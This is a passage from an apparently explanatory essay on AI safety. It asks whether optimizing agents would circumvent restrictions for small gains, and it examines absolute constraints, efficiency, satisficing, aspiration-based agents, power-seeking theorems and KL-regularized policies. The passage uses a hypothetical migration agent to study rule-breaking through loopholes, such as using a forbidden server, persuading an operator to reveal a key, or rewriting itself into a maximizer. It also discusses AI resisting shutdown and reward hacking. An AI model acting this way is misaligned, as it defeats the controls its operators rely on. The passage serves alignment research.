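Christiano's and Redwood's estimates both apply to an AI that has already taken power, and so has already defeated the restrictions people placed on it. Leaving Earth its sunlight would then take almost none of the AI's resources, whereas accepting shutdown earlier might have meant giving up nearly everything it expected to achieve. An AI that cared enough about people to give up a millionth of its resources for them might therefore spare their lives once in power, but still not accept shutdown before then.

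### Absolute constraints

A large enough gain can outweigh any fixed weight placed on a restriction. In *Absolutist AI*, Mitchell Barrington (2023) proposes giving AI systems absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts however much good they would do. In the simplest version, the agent first compares how well each option upholds its duties and considers expected value only to break ties.

For an off-switch, this would remove the balancing problem in MIRI's shutdown model, where designers have to match the value of shutdown to the value of normal operation. The agent could prefer that nobody press the button and still have a duty not to interfere.

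The difficulty is how to treat risk. Barrington points out that banning only acts that are certain to kill someone would allow very dangerous acts, while banning any risk of killing would rule out driving to the supermarket. The migration agent would face the same problem with a duty never to run jobs on the reserved server. Suppose it has four plans, and even doing nothing leaves a tiny chance that one of its old jobs will restart there.

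| Plan | Chance of finishing the migration | Chance of running on the reserved server |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.000001 |
| Use its own machine | 0.990 | 0.0001 |
| Use a shared queue | 0.9905 | 0.004 |
| Use the reserved server | 0.991 | 1 |

If running on the reserved server carries a penalty of 1,000, weighted by its probability, the agent uses its own machine. That plan scores 0.990 − 0.1 = 0.89, and every other plan scores below zero. Under an absolute constraint, the agent does nothing, because doing nothing has the lowest chance of a violation. The migration no longer affects its choice. If shutting down the whole server could halve the remaining one-in-a-million risk, the agent would do that too, whatever the consequences for other teams. A tiny difference in the risk of breaking the rule is now enough to decide the choice, as a tiny gain was before.

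Barrington proposes rounding the expected violation before comparing options. If the agent rounds to the nearest 0.01, the first three plans all count as zero, and it chooses between them by expected value. It can now do useful work, but it picks the shared queue, accepting 40 times the risk of using its own machine to gain 0.0005. Barrington expects a violation to count as bad in the agent's values as well as in its duties. In this example, that would make the agent choose its own machine only if a violation had a value below about −0.13, where a finished migration is worth 1. Below the rounding limit, the agent still maximizes expected value and acts on small gains.

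Small risks also add up. If the agent used the shared queue on 250 nights, it would have a 63 per cent chance of running on the reserved server at least once. Barrington suggests making the rounding finer as an agent uses up its allowance of risk, so that it cannot split a forbidden act into many permitted ones.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists absolute constraints among the features of morality that expected-utility maximization may struggle to accommodate. Barrington shows why with a man named Ronnie, who has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. Ronnie is pointing a revolver at a woman, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in place, firing will kill her but save many other people. Otherwise, firing will only frighten her. If Ronnie knew whether the loaded chamber was in place, he should not fire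 in either case. But if he does not know, the 1 per cent risk of killing may round to zero, and he should then fire for the chance of saving many lives. An expected-utility maximizer could not choose this way, because an option that is worse in every case is also worse on average. An agent with Barrington's constraints therefore does not satisfy the argument's first premise.

Barrington expects an agent bound by duties to look for loopholes in them, so designers would have to specify each duty precisely and train the agent to hold it. An AI forbidden to kill people, for instance, might make their lives so miserable that they killed themselves. In one of his designs, a maximizer proposes actions and a separate "vetoer" rejects those with unacceptable risks. The maximizer would learn to stop proposing whatever the vetoer rejects, but it would also have reason to propose any harmful plan that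 the vetoer failed to recognize.

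## Would a superintelligent agent find every small gain?

An agent with a reason to look for loopholes may still fail to find one. The argument's third premise requires that a way around the restriction exists and that the agent finds it, and the migration example assumed both. Yudkowsky expects very capable agents to find such loopholes because of a property he calls efficiency.

### Efficiency, markets and chess

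Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines two kinds of efficiency, both relative to an observer and a domain. An agent is epistemically efficient if the observer cannot predict which way its estimates will be wrong. It is instrumentally efficient if its strategy always achieves at least as much expected utility, by its own preferences, as the best strategy the observer can think of. An agent might therefore be efficient at chess relative to a beginner but not to a grandmaster. Yudkowsky drops these qualifiers only for an agent that is efficient in both senses, relative to all of humanity and in every domain, and he considers such an agent "almost surely superintelligent".

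An epistemically efficient agent can still make mistakes. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains. But nobody should expect to predict that it will overestimate the number by 10 per cent, because it could follow the same reasoning and correct its estimate. A commenter on the article tried to prove this by arguing that if a superintelligence corrects every bias it knows about, and predicts its own remaining errors better than people can, then people cannot find a bias it has missed. The proof depends mostly on the second assumption, which anyone who doubts that the AI is efficient will probably doubt too.

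Yudkowsky models epistemic efficiency on the efficient market hypothesis, as economists apply it to the short-term prices of heavily traded assets. He and Soares explain the idea in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, from the online resources for their 2025 book. Suppose your uncle buys Nintendo shares at $14.81 because he liked *Super Mario Bros.* The price already reflects what he knows, because if nobody in finance had heard of the game, the first hedge fund to find out would have bought shares and pushed the price up. Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred the name "inexploitable prices", since the hypothesis is only that certain prices are hard to exploit. Even that has exceptions, and they mention friends who made money by predicting how COVID lockdowns would affect the stock market.

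Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* illustrates instrumental efficiency by comparing a chess engine from 1985 with one from 2015. A moderately strong amateur might beat the older engine and notice quirks in its play, such as moving its queen more than necessary. Without a computer's help, the amateur could find no such flaw in the newer engine's play. If one of its moves looked bad, the amateur should conclude that they had missed something.

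A small advantage in skill does not justify that much deference. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a moderately better player will usually beat you but will sometimes make blunders that you recognize. The former world champion Magnus Carlsen is efficient relative to most players, but not to the chess program Stockfish.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that these precedents are narrow. When he wrote the Arbital article, nobody knew of an instrumentally efficient agent outside very limited domains such as tic-tac-toe. Even when a chess program was far stronger than any human, a move that looked like a mistake could still be one. Markets set prices but do not choose strategies, and nobody knows how to spend $100 million on a market that would design a nuclear plant at least as good as any a person could propose.

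Corporations choose strategies inefficiently. A company's share price often rises when it dismisses a chief executive whom investors had long considered a mistake. The investors could see the error but could not profit by correcting it, so it persisted. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* imagines a company the size of Microsoft playing the board game Go in 2010. The company could have chosen its strongest player, but it probably would not have played much better than that person alone, because no known method combines many people's strategic skill efficiently.

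The expectation that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything is an extrapolation, with some support from systems that are very good at one game and from markets that predict well but do not act.

### Strategy X or strategy Y?

Yudkowsky mainly uses efficiency to rule out predictions about what an agent will do. His example is a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical agent whose only goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible. Suppose someone predicts that it will follow strategy X, and an observer thinks of strategy Y, which appears to yield more paperclips. If the agent is instrumentally efficient, the observer should expect it not to follow X. It might still follow X if Y has a flaw that the observer overlooked, or if X yields more than anyone expected. The observer should not be confident that the agent will follow Y either, because it may have found a better strategy.

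This inference is useful against hopeful stories, such as the idea that a paperclip maximizer would spare people because they make good trading partners. Yudkowsky suggests imagining a time machine in place of a mind. The machine checks how many paperclips the future would contain after each possible output, then produces the output that leads to the most. People considering this machine would ask whether a future with trade contains more paperclips than a future without people, rather than try to persuade the machine of the benefits of trade.

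Yudkowsky and Soares give an example from the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, in which an AI tries to exterminate life by lifting a city into the sky and dropping it like a meteor. In December 2024, they asked the language model GPT-4o whether the AI could have used more effective methods, and it promptly listed many, so an AI does not have to be superintelligent to see that some plans are poor.

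In the migration example, the agent can use its own machine (strategy X), with an expected utility of 0.990, or the reserved server (strategy Y), with an expected utility of 0.991. If the operators can see that the server scores higher, they should not expect an efficient agent to choose its own machine. Designers who notice a loophole that raises expected utility therefore cannot count on such an agent to overlook it.

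But the agent won't necessarily use the server. It might compress the database first and finish on its own machine with a probability of 0.993. An efficient agent will do at least as well as the best plan its operators can think of, but a compliant plan might do that well. The operators can seldom rule that out if the agent knows many more compliant plans than they do.

The inference is also weakest when the gain is small, because the observer is then more likely to be wrong about which strategy is better. Suppose the operators' estimate of the gain has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.005, and they have no other information. If they estimate a gain of 0.001, there is a 42 per cent chance that the compliant plan is at least as good. If they estimate a gain of 0.5, as on the night when the agent's own machine is failing, that chance is practically zero. People would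 therefore struggle to predict when a maximizer will break a rule for a small gain.

### Gains that nobody has noticed

An efficient agent has to match the best strategy people can think of, but it does not have to find every better strategy that exists. Yudkowsky warns that his time machine is more powerful in this respect than any real superintelligence. The machine could produce a 4,096-bit encryption key immediately because it checks the result of every possible output. An agent with limited computing power might never find the key but could still be efficient, because no person could find it either.

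Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes the general case as a landscape with one inaccessible peak surrounded by perfectly flat ground. Wrong guesses give no hint of where the peak is, so an advanced agent might do no better than a human. If the operators locked the reserved server with a strong encryption key, the agent might be unable to guess the key, but it could still look for another way in, such as persuading an operator to reveal it.

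Most practical problems are less like guessing a key and more like what Yudkowsky calls a rich domain, where more computing power keeps improving the best solution so far. He expects an advanced agent in such a domain to consider possibilities people have not thought of, and perhaps to use facts they do not know. This is a good reason to expect it to find some loopholes its designers missed, though not necessarily all of them.

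### The cost of looking

The comparison with markets has another limit, which economists identified long before Yudkowsky made the comparison. Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), argue that prices cannot reflect all available information if information is costly to gather. If prices did reflect it all, traders who paid for research would do no better than traders who only looked at the price, so nobody would pay. But if nobody paid, prices would not reflect any research, and a trader could profit by doing some.

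In their model, the return on a risky asset has two parts. Traders can learn the first part by paying a cost, c, but nobody can learn the second. Traders who do not pay try to infer the first part from the asset's price, but random changes in supply also move the price, so they can infer it only imperfectly. Traders switch between paying and not paying until both give the same expected utility. As long as some traders pay and others do not, the result is

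1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n.

Here ρ² is the squared correlation between the price and the part of the return that traders can learn, so at a value of 1 the price would reveal that part completely. The traders' risk aversion is a, and n is the variance of the learnable part divided by the variance of the unlearnable part. If n is 1 and a × c is 0.05, ρ² is about 0.89. If the cost of research, c, falls to a tenth of its value, ρ² rises to about 0.99. Prices come close to full efficiency when information is cheap, but enough mispricing remains to cover the cost of the traders' research.

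Searching for better plans also takes time and computing power that an agent could use for something else. A maximizer that takes this into account will stop searching when it expects to gain less from further search than from using those resources elsewhere.

Suppose the migration agent has a compliant plan worth 0.990 and has not yet thought of using the reserved server. Another round of search would delay the migration and lower the chance of finishing by 0.002. The agent estimates a one-in-five chance of finding a plan that is better by 0.005, so the expected improvement is 0.001, which is less than the loss from the delay. It therefore stops searching and complies, even if a profitable loophole exists. The agent still meets the argument's first premise, that it is a maximizer, because it also decides whether to search by comparing expected utilities, but it fails the third premise.

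This protection weakens as agents become more capable. If the agent could search ten times as fast, another round would lower its chance of finishing by only 0.0002, and it would keep looking. An agent that also cared about future migrations would have more reason to search, because it could use the same loophole again. A gain of 0.001 per migration adds up to ten extra successes over 10,000 migrations, which might easily justify one long search. Traders have a weaker incentive to search because others can infer their discoveries from the price, whereas an agent can keep the whole benefit of its search.

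An agent may leave large loopholes undiscovered as well as small ones. If it has one chance in 10,000 of finding a gain of 0.5, the expected improvement from searching is only 0.00005, so it may decide not to look.

The effort of searching also doesn't deter an agent from using an option it already knows about, because any effort spent finding it is in the past. An agent instructed not to use a particular server learns from the instruction that the server exists. It might also come across a loophole while looking for compliant plans.

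### Does the argument need efficiency?

In a comment on Arbital, Christiano objected to Yudkowsky's emphasis on efficiency. He had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that depended on epistemic efficiency, which he roughly equated with being "smarter in every way" than people. Discussions of AI safety are usually about systems that are smarter in some ways, and he did not think the problem became fundamentally different when a system was smarter in all of them. He wrote that efficiency was sufficient for many interesting phenomena but necessary for almost none of them.

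He even thought that assuming an AI was smarter in every way made the safety problem easier. As a first step, he was willing to assume something like epistemic efficiency relative to an average college graduate, meaning that the AI would make no errors the graduate could predict, including errors about what people want.

Yudkowsky replied that efficiency is extremely plausible given enough cognitive power. He also valued it as a short answer to people who expect a very capable AI to choose a plan that a human can see is inferior. But he agreed that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered".

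Christiano's objection makes the argument about restrictions easier to defend, because the argument's third premise requires only that the agent find one way around a restriction that yields a positive gain. Companies are far from efficient, but their accountants still find loopholes in tax law. The stronger claim, that an agent will never choose a plan worse than the best one people can see, does require efficiency. Even that claim does not cover every small gain, since some are too well hidden or take too much effort to find.

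Inefficient agents may also be harder to make safe. A commenter on Arbital observed that Yudkowsky often describes safety problems as hard specifically for agents that are not yet epistemically efficient, especially at predicting human behaviour. If the migration agent underestimates how often operators check the reserved server, for example, it might break the rule for a gain that does not exist.

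## Do satisficers and approximate maximizers avoid the problem?

Designers who worry that an agent will act on every gain it finds might limit its goal by giving it a task it can finish. They might instead change its choice rule so that it accepts any option that is good enough.

### A goal that can be finished

Arbital describes an AI with the task of painting one car pink. Its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing. Like the robot with the cauldron, the AI may still go to extremes, because a 0.9999 chance of a pink car has higher expected utility than a 0.999 chance. A maximizer will even turn all reachable matter into pink cars if that makes success slightly more likely. The migration agent has a goal of the same form, so it too acts on any remaining gain in the probability of success.

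Arbital calls the property designers want here "mild optimization". A mild optimizer told to paint a car paints it and stops, without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score. Penalizing side effects would not make an agent mild, because a maximizer would then work as hard as possible to reduce its measured side effects to zero. That effort would tend to expose any subtle flaw in the measure.

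### Accepting any option that is good enough

Satisficers judge options against a fixed threshold, whereas an epsilon-optimal agent accepts any option within epsilon of the best. Suppose the migration agent is epsilon-optimal, with an epsilon of 0.01. On an ordinary night, its best plan is to use the reserved server, which scores 0.991, so it accepts any plan that scores at least 0.981. Using its own machine scores 0.990, so the agent may do either.

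*Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) describes the standard model of satisficing, in which an agent explores until it finds an action above its aspiration level, then stops searching and keeps choosing that action. Which acceptable action it chooses therefore depends on the order in which it searches. The migration agent complies and never looks for a loophole if it considers its own machine first, but it breaks the rule if the operators' instruction makes it consider the reserved server first. Designers who control the search order could get reliable compliance on ordinary nights, which a maximizer would not give them.

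An agent might instead choose at random from all the acceptable plans, each equally likely. If 60 of 100 acceptable plans circumvent the restriction, the agent has a 60 per cent chance of circumventing it, however much or little it gains by doing so. But that figure depends on how the agent counts plans. If it counts ten possible start times for each circumventing plan as ten separate plans, 600 of 640 plans circumvent the restriction, and the chance rises to about 94 per cent.

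For an approximate maximizer, the size of the gain, g, matters again. When the best option breaks the rule, the best compliant option is worse by exactly g, so compliance remains acceptable only if g is at most epsilon.

| Gain from circumvention | Maximizer | Epsilon-optimal agent |
|---|---|---|
| g greater than ε | circumvents | circumvents |
| g between 0 and ε | circumvents | may do either |
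| g between −ε and 0 | complies | may do either |
| g less than −ε | complies | complies |

The third row counts against the epsilon-optimal agent, which might break the rule for no benefit at all.

Designers also have to decide what epsilon applies to. If the migration agent has to come within 0.01 of the best expected result on each night, it can comply every night. If it instead has to come within 0.01 of the best expected number of successful migrations over 10,000 nights, it can comply on at most ten nights, because each night of compliance lowers that number by 0.001.

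With a fixed threshold, better loopholes do not make compliance unacceptable. If the threshold is 0.95, using its own machine at 0.990 is good enough for the agent even if another plan offers 0.99999999. But on the night when the machine is failing, the best compliant plan is worth 0.490, which is below the threshold. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) reports that in its model of satisficing, exploration does not settle when the satisfaction level is too high. The migration agent would likewise have a reason to keep searching until it found a plan that broke the rule. Designers could lower the threshold to 0.49, but the agent might then do its job badly on ordinary nights.

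### Does the choice rule make a difference across many goals?

If an agent picks evenly at random among acceptable plans, its chance of circumventing the restriction depends on how many of those plans circumvent it and how many comply. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove a more general result about how many of the goals an agent might have favour the larger set of outcomes.

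Their introductory example comes from the video game *Pac-Man*. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. A maximizer survives under four of them. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks with equal probability between the outcomes worth 10 and 5. Under two assignments death is worth 0, so the satisficer always survives. Under the other four, death and one of the fruits are both acceptable, so it survives half the time.

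The satisficer, the maximizer and an agent that picks an outcome at random all have the same average chance of survival over the six assignments, two-thirds. This is because two of the three outcomes involve survival, and none of these choice rules treats an outcome differently because of its name.

Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule "retargetable" if changing its parameters can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Here the parameters are the utilities, and the change is a permutation, which reassigns the same numbers to different outcomes. Suppose a set B contains n copies of a set A, meaning that swapping outcomes can turn A into each of n parts of B. For example, the two fruits are two copies of the single outcome of death. Then, for any utility function, at least n times as many permutations make the agent more likely to choose from B than from A as make it more likely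 to choose from A than from B.

The theorem requires finite sets of options, and the swaps must leave the full set of options unchanged. It covers maximizers, satisficers that choose uniformly at random among good-enough options, softmax policies, quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution, and even agents that minimize utility. Another theorem extends the result to any choice rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities. Under the theorem's conditions, if a restriction blocks most of the outcomes an agent could otherwise reach, most permutations of the agent's utilities favour getting past the restriction, even if the agent is a satisficer.

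Turner and Tadepalli do not claim to prove that people will build power-seeking AI. They exclude systems that share human interests and systems that nobody can retarget, such as a program that always takes the same action. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) applies their definitions to trained agents and assumes that training produces a policy that is optimal on the training data.

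The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that permutations reveal much about what an agent will do. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) concentrates on an earlier theorem about optimal policies by Turner and other colleagues, but he expects many of his objections to apply to its successors. He argues that an agent whose utility function favours shutdown will shut down, even if most permutations of that function favour staying on, because the agent "maximizes her values and not involutions thereof" (an involution here is a permutation that swaps pairs of outcomes).

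He also imagines designers replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland, where an agent might count sheep forever. The theorem's method of counting would then imply that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. Either designers can solve the problem that easily, or a sophisticated agent would recognize that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. In the second case, the number of states was already a poor guide to what the agent would favour. Counting the migration agent's plans has the same weakness, because listing more start times changes the count without changing anything important.

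Thorstad's objection is a good reason not to use the theorem to predict what a particular satisficer will do, which depends on its utility function, its threshold and how it breaks ties. But the theorem undermines the hope that satisficing will make an agent safe when its designers do not know its goal.

The argument may also be more informative about large gains than small ones. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves that neither power nor any other convergent instrumental goal can rank all the options an agent might face. The paper argues that results of this kind are more likely to predict behaviour if agents have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power, which is far more than a little spare capacity on a reserved server would give them.

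### Satisficers that become maximizers

Even a satisficer with a safe search order might not remain a satisficer. Stuart Armstrong, who devised utility indifference, argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a satisficer able to rewrite itself has an easy way to reach its threshold. His argument rests on the inequality

E[U | an agent maximizes U] ≥ E[U | the agent satisfices U].

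A satisficer can expect more utility if it becomes a maximizer, because a maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one. Armstrong allows for an exception if other agents punish maximizers. If a satisficer's strategy for reaching its threshold is complicated, it may be simpler to become a maximizer and leave the strategy to its new self.

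A commenter asked why a satisficer that already expected to reach its threshold would bother to become a maximizer. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would also meet the requirement. This shows that a satisficer could become a maximizer and still meet its requirement, which is a weaker claim than that it would want to become one.

Another commenter, BruceyB, described a case in which a satisficer has to rewrite itself. Sally has a target of 9 paperclips and is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5 paperclips, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would wait for the 10 and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Rewriting herself as a maximizer is the only way to reach her target.

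The example depends on a target so high that only the best strategy meets it. If Sally's target were 8.5, she could remain a satisficer. The example also depends on her choosing one move at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy before the toss, she would plan to refuse the 9 and would not need to rewrite herself, although she would then behave exactly like a maximizer.

A satisficer can create a maximizer without rewriting itself. The migration agent might write a short script that estimates every available server's chance of finishing the job and sends the job to the highest-scoring one. The script easily meets the agent's threshold of 0.95, but it will choose the reserved server for a gain of 0.001. Arbital points out that in many steps of reasoning, taking the highest-ranking solution is just as easy as taking a random high-ranking one.

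Arbital describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A choice rule is reflectively consistent if an agent using it can approve of building another agent that uses the same rule. It is reflectively stable if the agent would also keep that rule when it modifies itself or builds other agents. A satisficer can approve of building another satisficer, but it can just as easily approve of building a maximizer. In Sally's case, satisficing is not even reflectively consistent, because remaining a satisficer is unacceptable under her own rule.

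Experiments on self-modifying AI systems are still far from testing this. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), six language models repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions that guide their answers. Over 54 runs, whether a model settled on a final prompt depended mainly on the model and much less on its assigned objective. Anthropic's two models settled in every run, while GPT-4o almost never did. Some AI systems evidently stop revising sooner than others, but rewriting a prompt is very different from replacing a satisficing rule with arg-max.

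### The other-izer problem

Yudkowsky calls the search for a better choice rule the "other-izer" problem. Arbital's *Other-izing (wanted: new optimization idiom)* explains what is wrong with the existing rules. A realistic agent cannot maximize, because it lacks the computing power to calculate the expected utility of every possible action.

Satisficing is more practical but can be oddly wasteful. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and the agent has a plan worth 0.98. It could instead accept a lottery with a 97 per cent chance of carrying out that plan and a 3 per cent chance of doing something worthless, because the expected value is still just above 0.95. People would be disturbed if an otherwise well-designed AI took that gamble.

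A third kind of agent, a "meliorizer", replaces its current policy only with one of higher expected utility. It can approve of another meliorizer, but becoming a maximizer might have even higher expected utility. Meliorizing also would not solve the problem of small gains. If the migration agent's current policy were to use its own machine, it would switch to the reserved server after discovering it, for a gain of 0.001.

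Arbital's ideal replacement would suit an agent with limited computing power, be reflectively stable, and have an adjustable setting for how hard the agent optimizes. Building a powerful maximizer would count as optimizing too hard, even if it took the agent little effort. Arbital describes quantilizers as possible progress because, unlike satisficers, they are not indifferent to becoming maximizers.

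In 2017 Armstrong offered a partial counterexample to the idea that non-maximizers turn into maximizers. His "doubly bounded satisficer" tries to keep expected utility between a lower limit, q, and an upper limit, r. In general it will not become a maximizer of its utility function, because maximizing might take expected utility above r.

The limits q and r matter a great deal, however. Suppose an agent sees two numbers, each drawn at random between 0 and 1, and receives whichever it chooses. If q and r are just below and just above ½, it can choose without looking. If they are just below and just above ⅔, it has to take the larger number almost every time, because ⅔ is the most any policy can achieve on average.

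An upper limit does not keep an agent from breaking rules either. If the migration agent had to keep its chance of success between 0.985 and 0.9905, using the reserved server would exceed the limit, at 0.991. But the agent could use the server and abandon the job once in every thousand attempts, which would lower its chance of success to about 0.990.

### Aspirations in place of a utility function

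Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and colleagues extend the idea of an acceptable range in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024). They give an agent several measures of what happens and a set of acceptable average totals, called its aspiration. A shopper's aspiration might be to buy ten apples or oranges in any combination for at most €1 each. The agent never combines the measures into a single score.

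With only one measure, the method works as follows.

1. Working backwards from the end of the task, the agent calculates the lowest and highest totals it could expect from each situation.
2. It picks any action it likes, using whatever criteria its designers have chosen.
3. If that action would make the expected total too high or too low, the agent mixes in some probability of another action that pulls the total the other way.
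4. After acting, it sets a new acceptable range for the situation it has reached, and repeats the process.

Dima and colleagues prove that the agent's average totals will fall within its aspiration if some policy can achieve this. The proof also assumes that the agent knows the probability of every result of every action, that there are finitely many situations, and that none recurs. These conditions fit a small planning problem better than a company's network. Preliminary experiments suggest that an agent with a single measure could learn the necessary values instead of calculating them.

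The main advantage is the freedom in the second step. A maximizer usually has only one acceptable action, but an agent with an aspiration may have many, so its designers can steer it towards safer ones. They could favour actions close to those of a trusted default policy, or actions that leave the agent less able to disrupt its surroundings if it fails. Dima and colleagues advise against choosing the action with the best safety score, since maximizing a flawed safety measure could cause the same trouble as maximizing a flawed goal. They prefer to choose at random, with safer actions more likely to be picked.

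Designers can also include unwanted events in the aspiration. For example, they might require the migration agent to finish with a probability of at least 0.95 and run on the reserved server with a probability of at most 0.01. On an ordinary night, the agent can meet both requirements by running on its own machine, while always using the server would break the second. But the agent could still deliberately use the server about one night in a hundred. If the designers forgot about the shared scheduler, the agent could also submit its job there, which would have the same effect as using the server but not count as a violation. On the night when its own machine is failing, no plan meets both requirements, so the guarantee does not apply.

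Aspirations handle one weakness of satisficing fairly well, because an agent that starts with only a lower limit may acquire upper limits as its acceptable range shrinks. It therefore avoids maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would. But the guarantee covers only the totals the designers measure, and it would not by itself stop the agent from building a maximizer as one of its steps.

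### The loss in performance

Companies may reject mild optimization even if it works. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers satisficers and quantilizers as ways to reduce reward hacking, because finding an unintended solution may take more optimization than finding the intended one. The paper argues that neither is likely to be a cost-effective safety measure, since both restrict an agent's planning everywhere, including where planning is harmless.

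The migration agent shows how hard that loss may be to avoid. With a threshold of 0.95, it could settle for a plan that fails 50 times in a thousand, when the compliant plan of using its own machine would fail only 10 times. Its owners could recover the difference by raising the threshold to 0.990. Raising it any further, even to 0.9905, would rule out the compliant plan and leave only the server.

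The mathematical results in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) suggest that a suitable middle setting may exist. The paper studies agents that maximize a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for what people want. Unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward, a sufficiently capable maximizer will cause a catastrophe. But however little information people can supply, there is some proxy with which a sufficiently constrained agent improves on the status quo, provided that the policies it might choose without that information differ in true reward. This result, which the paper calls "Goldilocks' Law", gives designers some reason to look for a good combination of proxy and constraint, but they would still have to find it without being able to measure the true reward.

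## How far does a small gain move a policy that chooses at random?

Designers can also constrain an agent by keeping its behaviour close to a policy they already trust. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The trusted policy, called the reference policy, might imitate human engineers or come from an earlier AI system. Designers let the agent improve on it but penalize departures from it.

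Developers of language models use this method in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well by it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that a language model trained only for a high score may exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore subtract from the score a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, often the model they started with.

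### The best policy under a KL penalty

The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a) / π₀(a)),

where π is the agent's policy, π₀ is the reference policy and the sum runs over all actions a. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and large if the agent often takes actions that the reference rarely takes. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. If an agent always takes an action to which the reference gives a probability of one in a million, its divergence is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats.

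An agent with KL regularization maximizes

Σ π(a) · S(a) − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where S(a) is the score of action a and β (beta) is the price of each nat. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy in a few lines. Adding a little probability to action a raises the average score in proportion to S(a), and raises the penalty in proportion to β · (ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) + 1). At the best policy, the first quantity minus the second is the same for every action. Otherwise the agent could do better by moving some probability from an action with a lower difference to one with a higher difference. Solving for π(a) gives

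π(a) = π₀(a) · exp(S(a)/β) / Z.

The agent multiplies each action's reference probability by exp(score/β), using that action's score, then divides by the total, Z, so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the reference gives every action the same probability, the result is a softmax policy with temperature β.

Physicists call this formula the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers in control theory and reinforcement learning had versions of it by 2010, and people who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

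The formula can also describe an agent with limited computing power. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give the example of an antelope that would be eaten before it had considered every escape route. They assume that changing one's prior behaviour takes resources, and derive the same exponential rule from a few axioms about how much it takes. The agent keeps to its prior behaviour when change takes very large amounts of resources, and becomes a maximizer as the amount approaches zero. An agent that chooses at random because thinking takes too many resources may therefore become more like a maximizer as computing becomes more efficient.

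### From a jump to a smooth shift

On an ordinary night, the migration agent's gain, g, from using the reserved server instead of its own machine is 0.001. Suppose the reference policy uses the server one time in a million. Dividing the server's probability by the other option's cancels Z and leaves

odds of circumvention = reference odds · exp(g/β).

A maximizer switches its choice as soon as g becomes positive, but under a KL penalty the odds change smoothly with g. They stay at the reference level if g is zero and fall below it if g is negative.

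| β | Factor exp(g/β) when g = 0.001 | Chance of using the server when g = 0.001 | Chance when the agent's own machine is failing (g = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.02 | 1 in a million | 2% |
| 0.001 | 2.7 | 2.7 in a million | almost 100% |
| 0.0001 | 22,000 | 2% | almost 100% |
| 0.00007 | 1.6 million | 62% | almost 100% |
| 0.00005 | 485 million | 99.8% | almost 100% |

The two options are equally likely when β = g/ln(1,000,000), or about 0.00007. For a given β, the agent is as likely to break the rule as not when the gain is about 13.8 × β. If β is 0.001, that gain is 0.0138, and the chance of circumvention rises from 1 per cent at a gain of 0.009 to 99 per cent at a gain of 0.018, so a policy that chooses at random can still have a fairly sharp threshold.

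The penalty therefore works much like the small weight on compliance described earlier, but designers do not have to list every way of breaking the rule, as long as the reference policy makes each of them unlikely.

A larger β also makes the company give up small legitimate improvements along with the illegitimate ones. At 0.05, the agent still does its job, because a 0.990 probability of finishing the migration multiplies the odds of choosing a plan over doing nothing by about 400 million. But it hardly distinguishes a compliant plan worth 0.992 from one worth 0.990.

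The effect of a given β also depends on the scale of the scores. If engineers multiply every score by 1,000 and leave β at 0.001, the factor for the ordinary night rises from 2.7 to exp(1,000).

### Many ways around the rule

If there are m equally good ways to circumvent the restriction, each with the same reference probability, the odds of circumvention are m times as high as with one. With β at 0.0001, the agent has a 2 per cent chance of circumventing the restriction if there is one way to do it, and a 69 per cent chance if there are a hundred. A reference policy can thus make each loophole seem negligible on its own and still offer little protection in a domain with many loopholes.

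However, listing more versions of the same plan does not raise the chance of circumvention here, although it did for the satisficer. If the agent lists ten possible start times for using the server, the reference probability of using it is divided among them and still totals one in a million. Longer lists would raise the chance if designers used a uniform reference, which gives each listed plan the same probability.

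### Quantilizers

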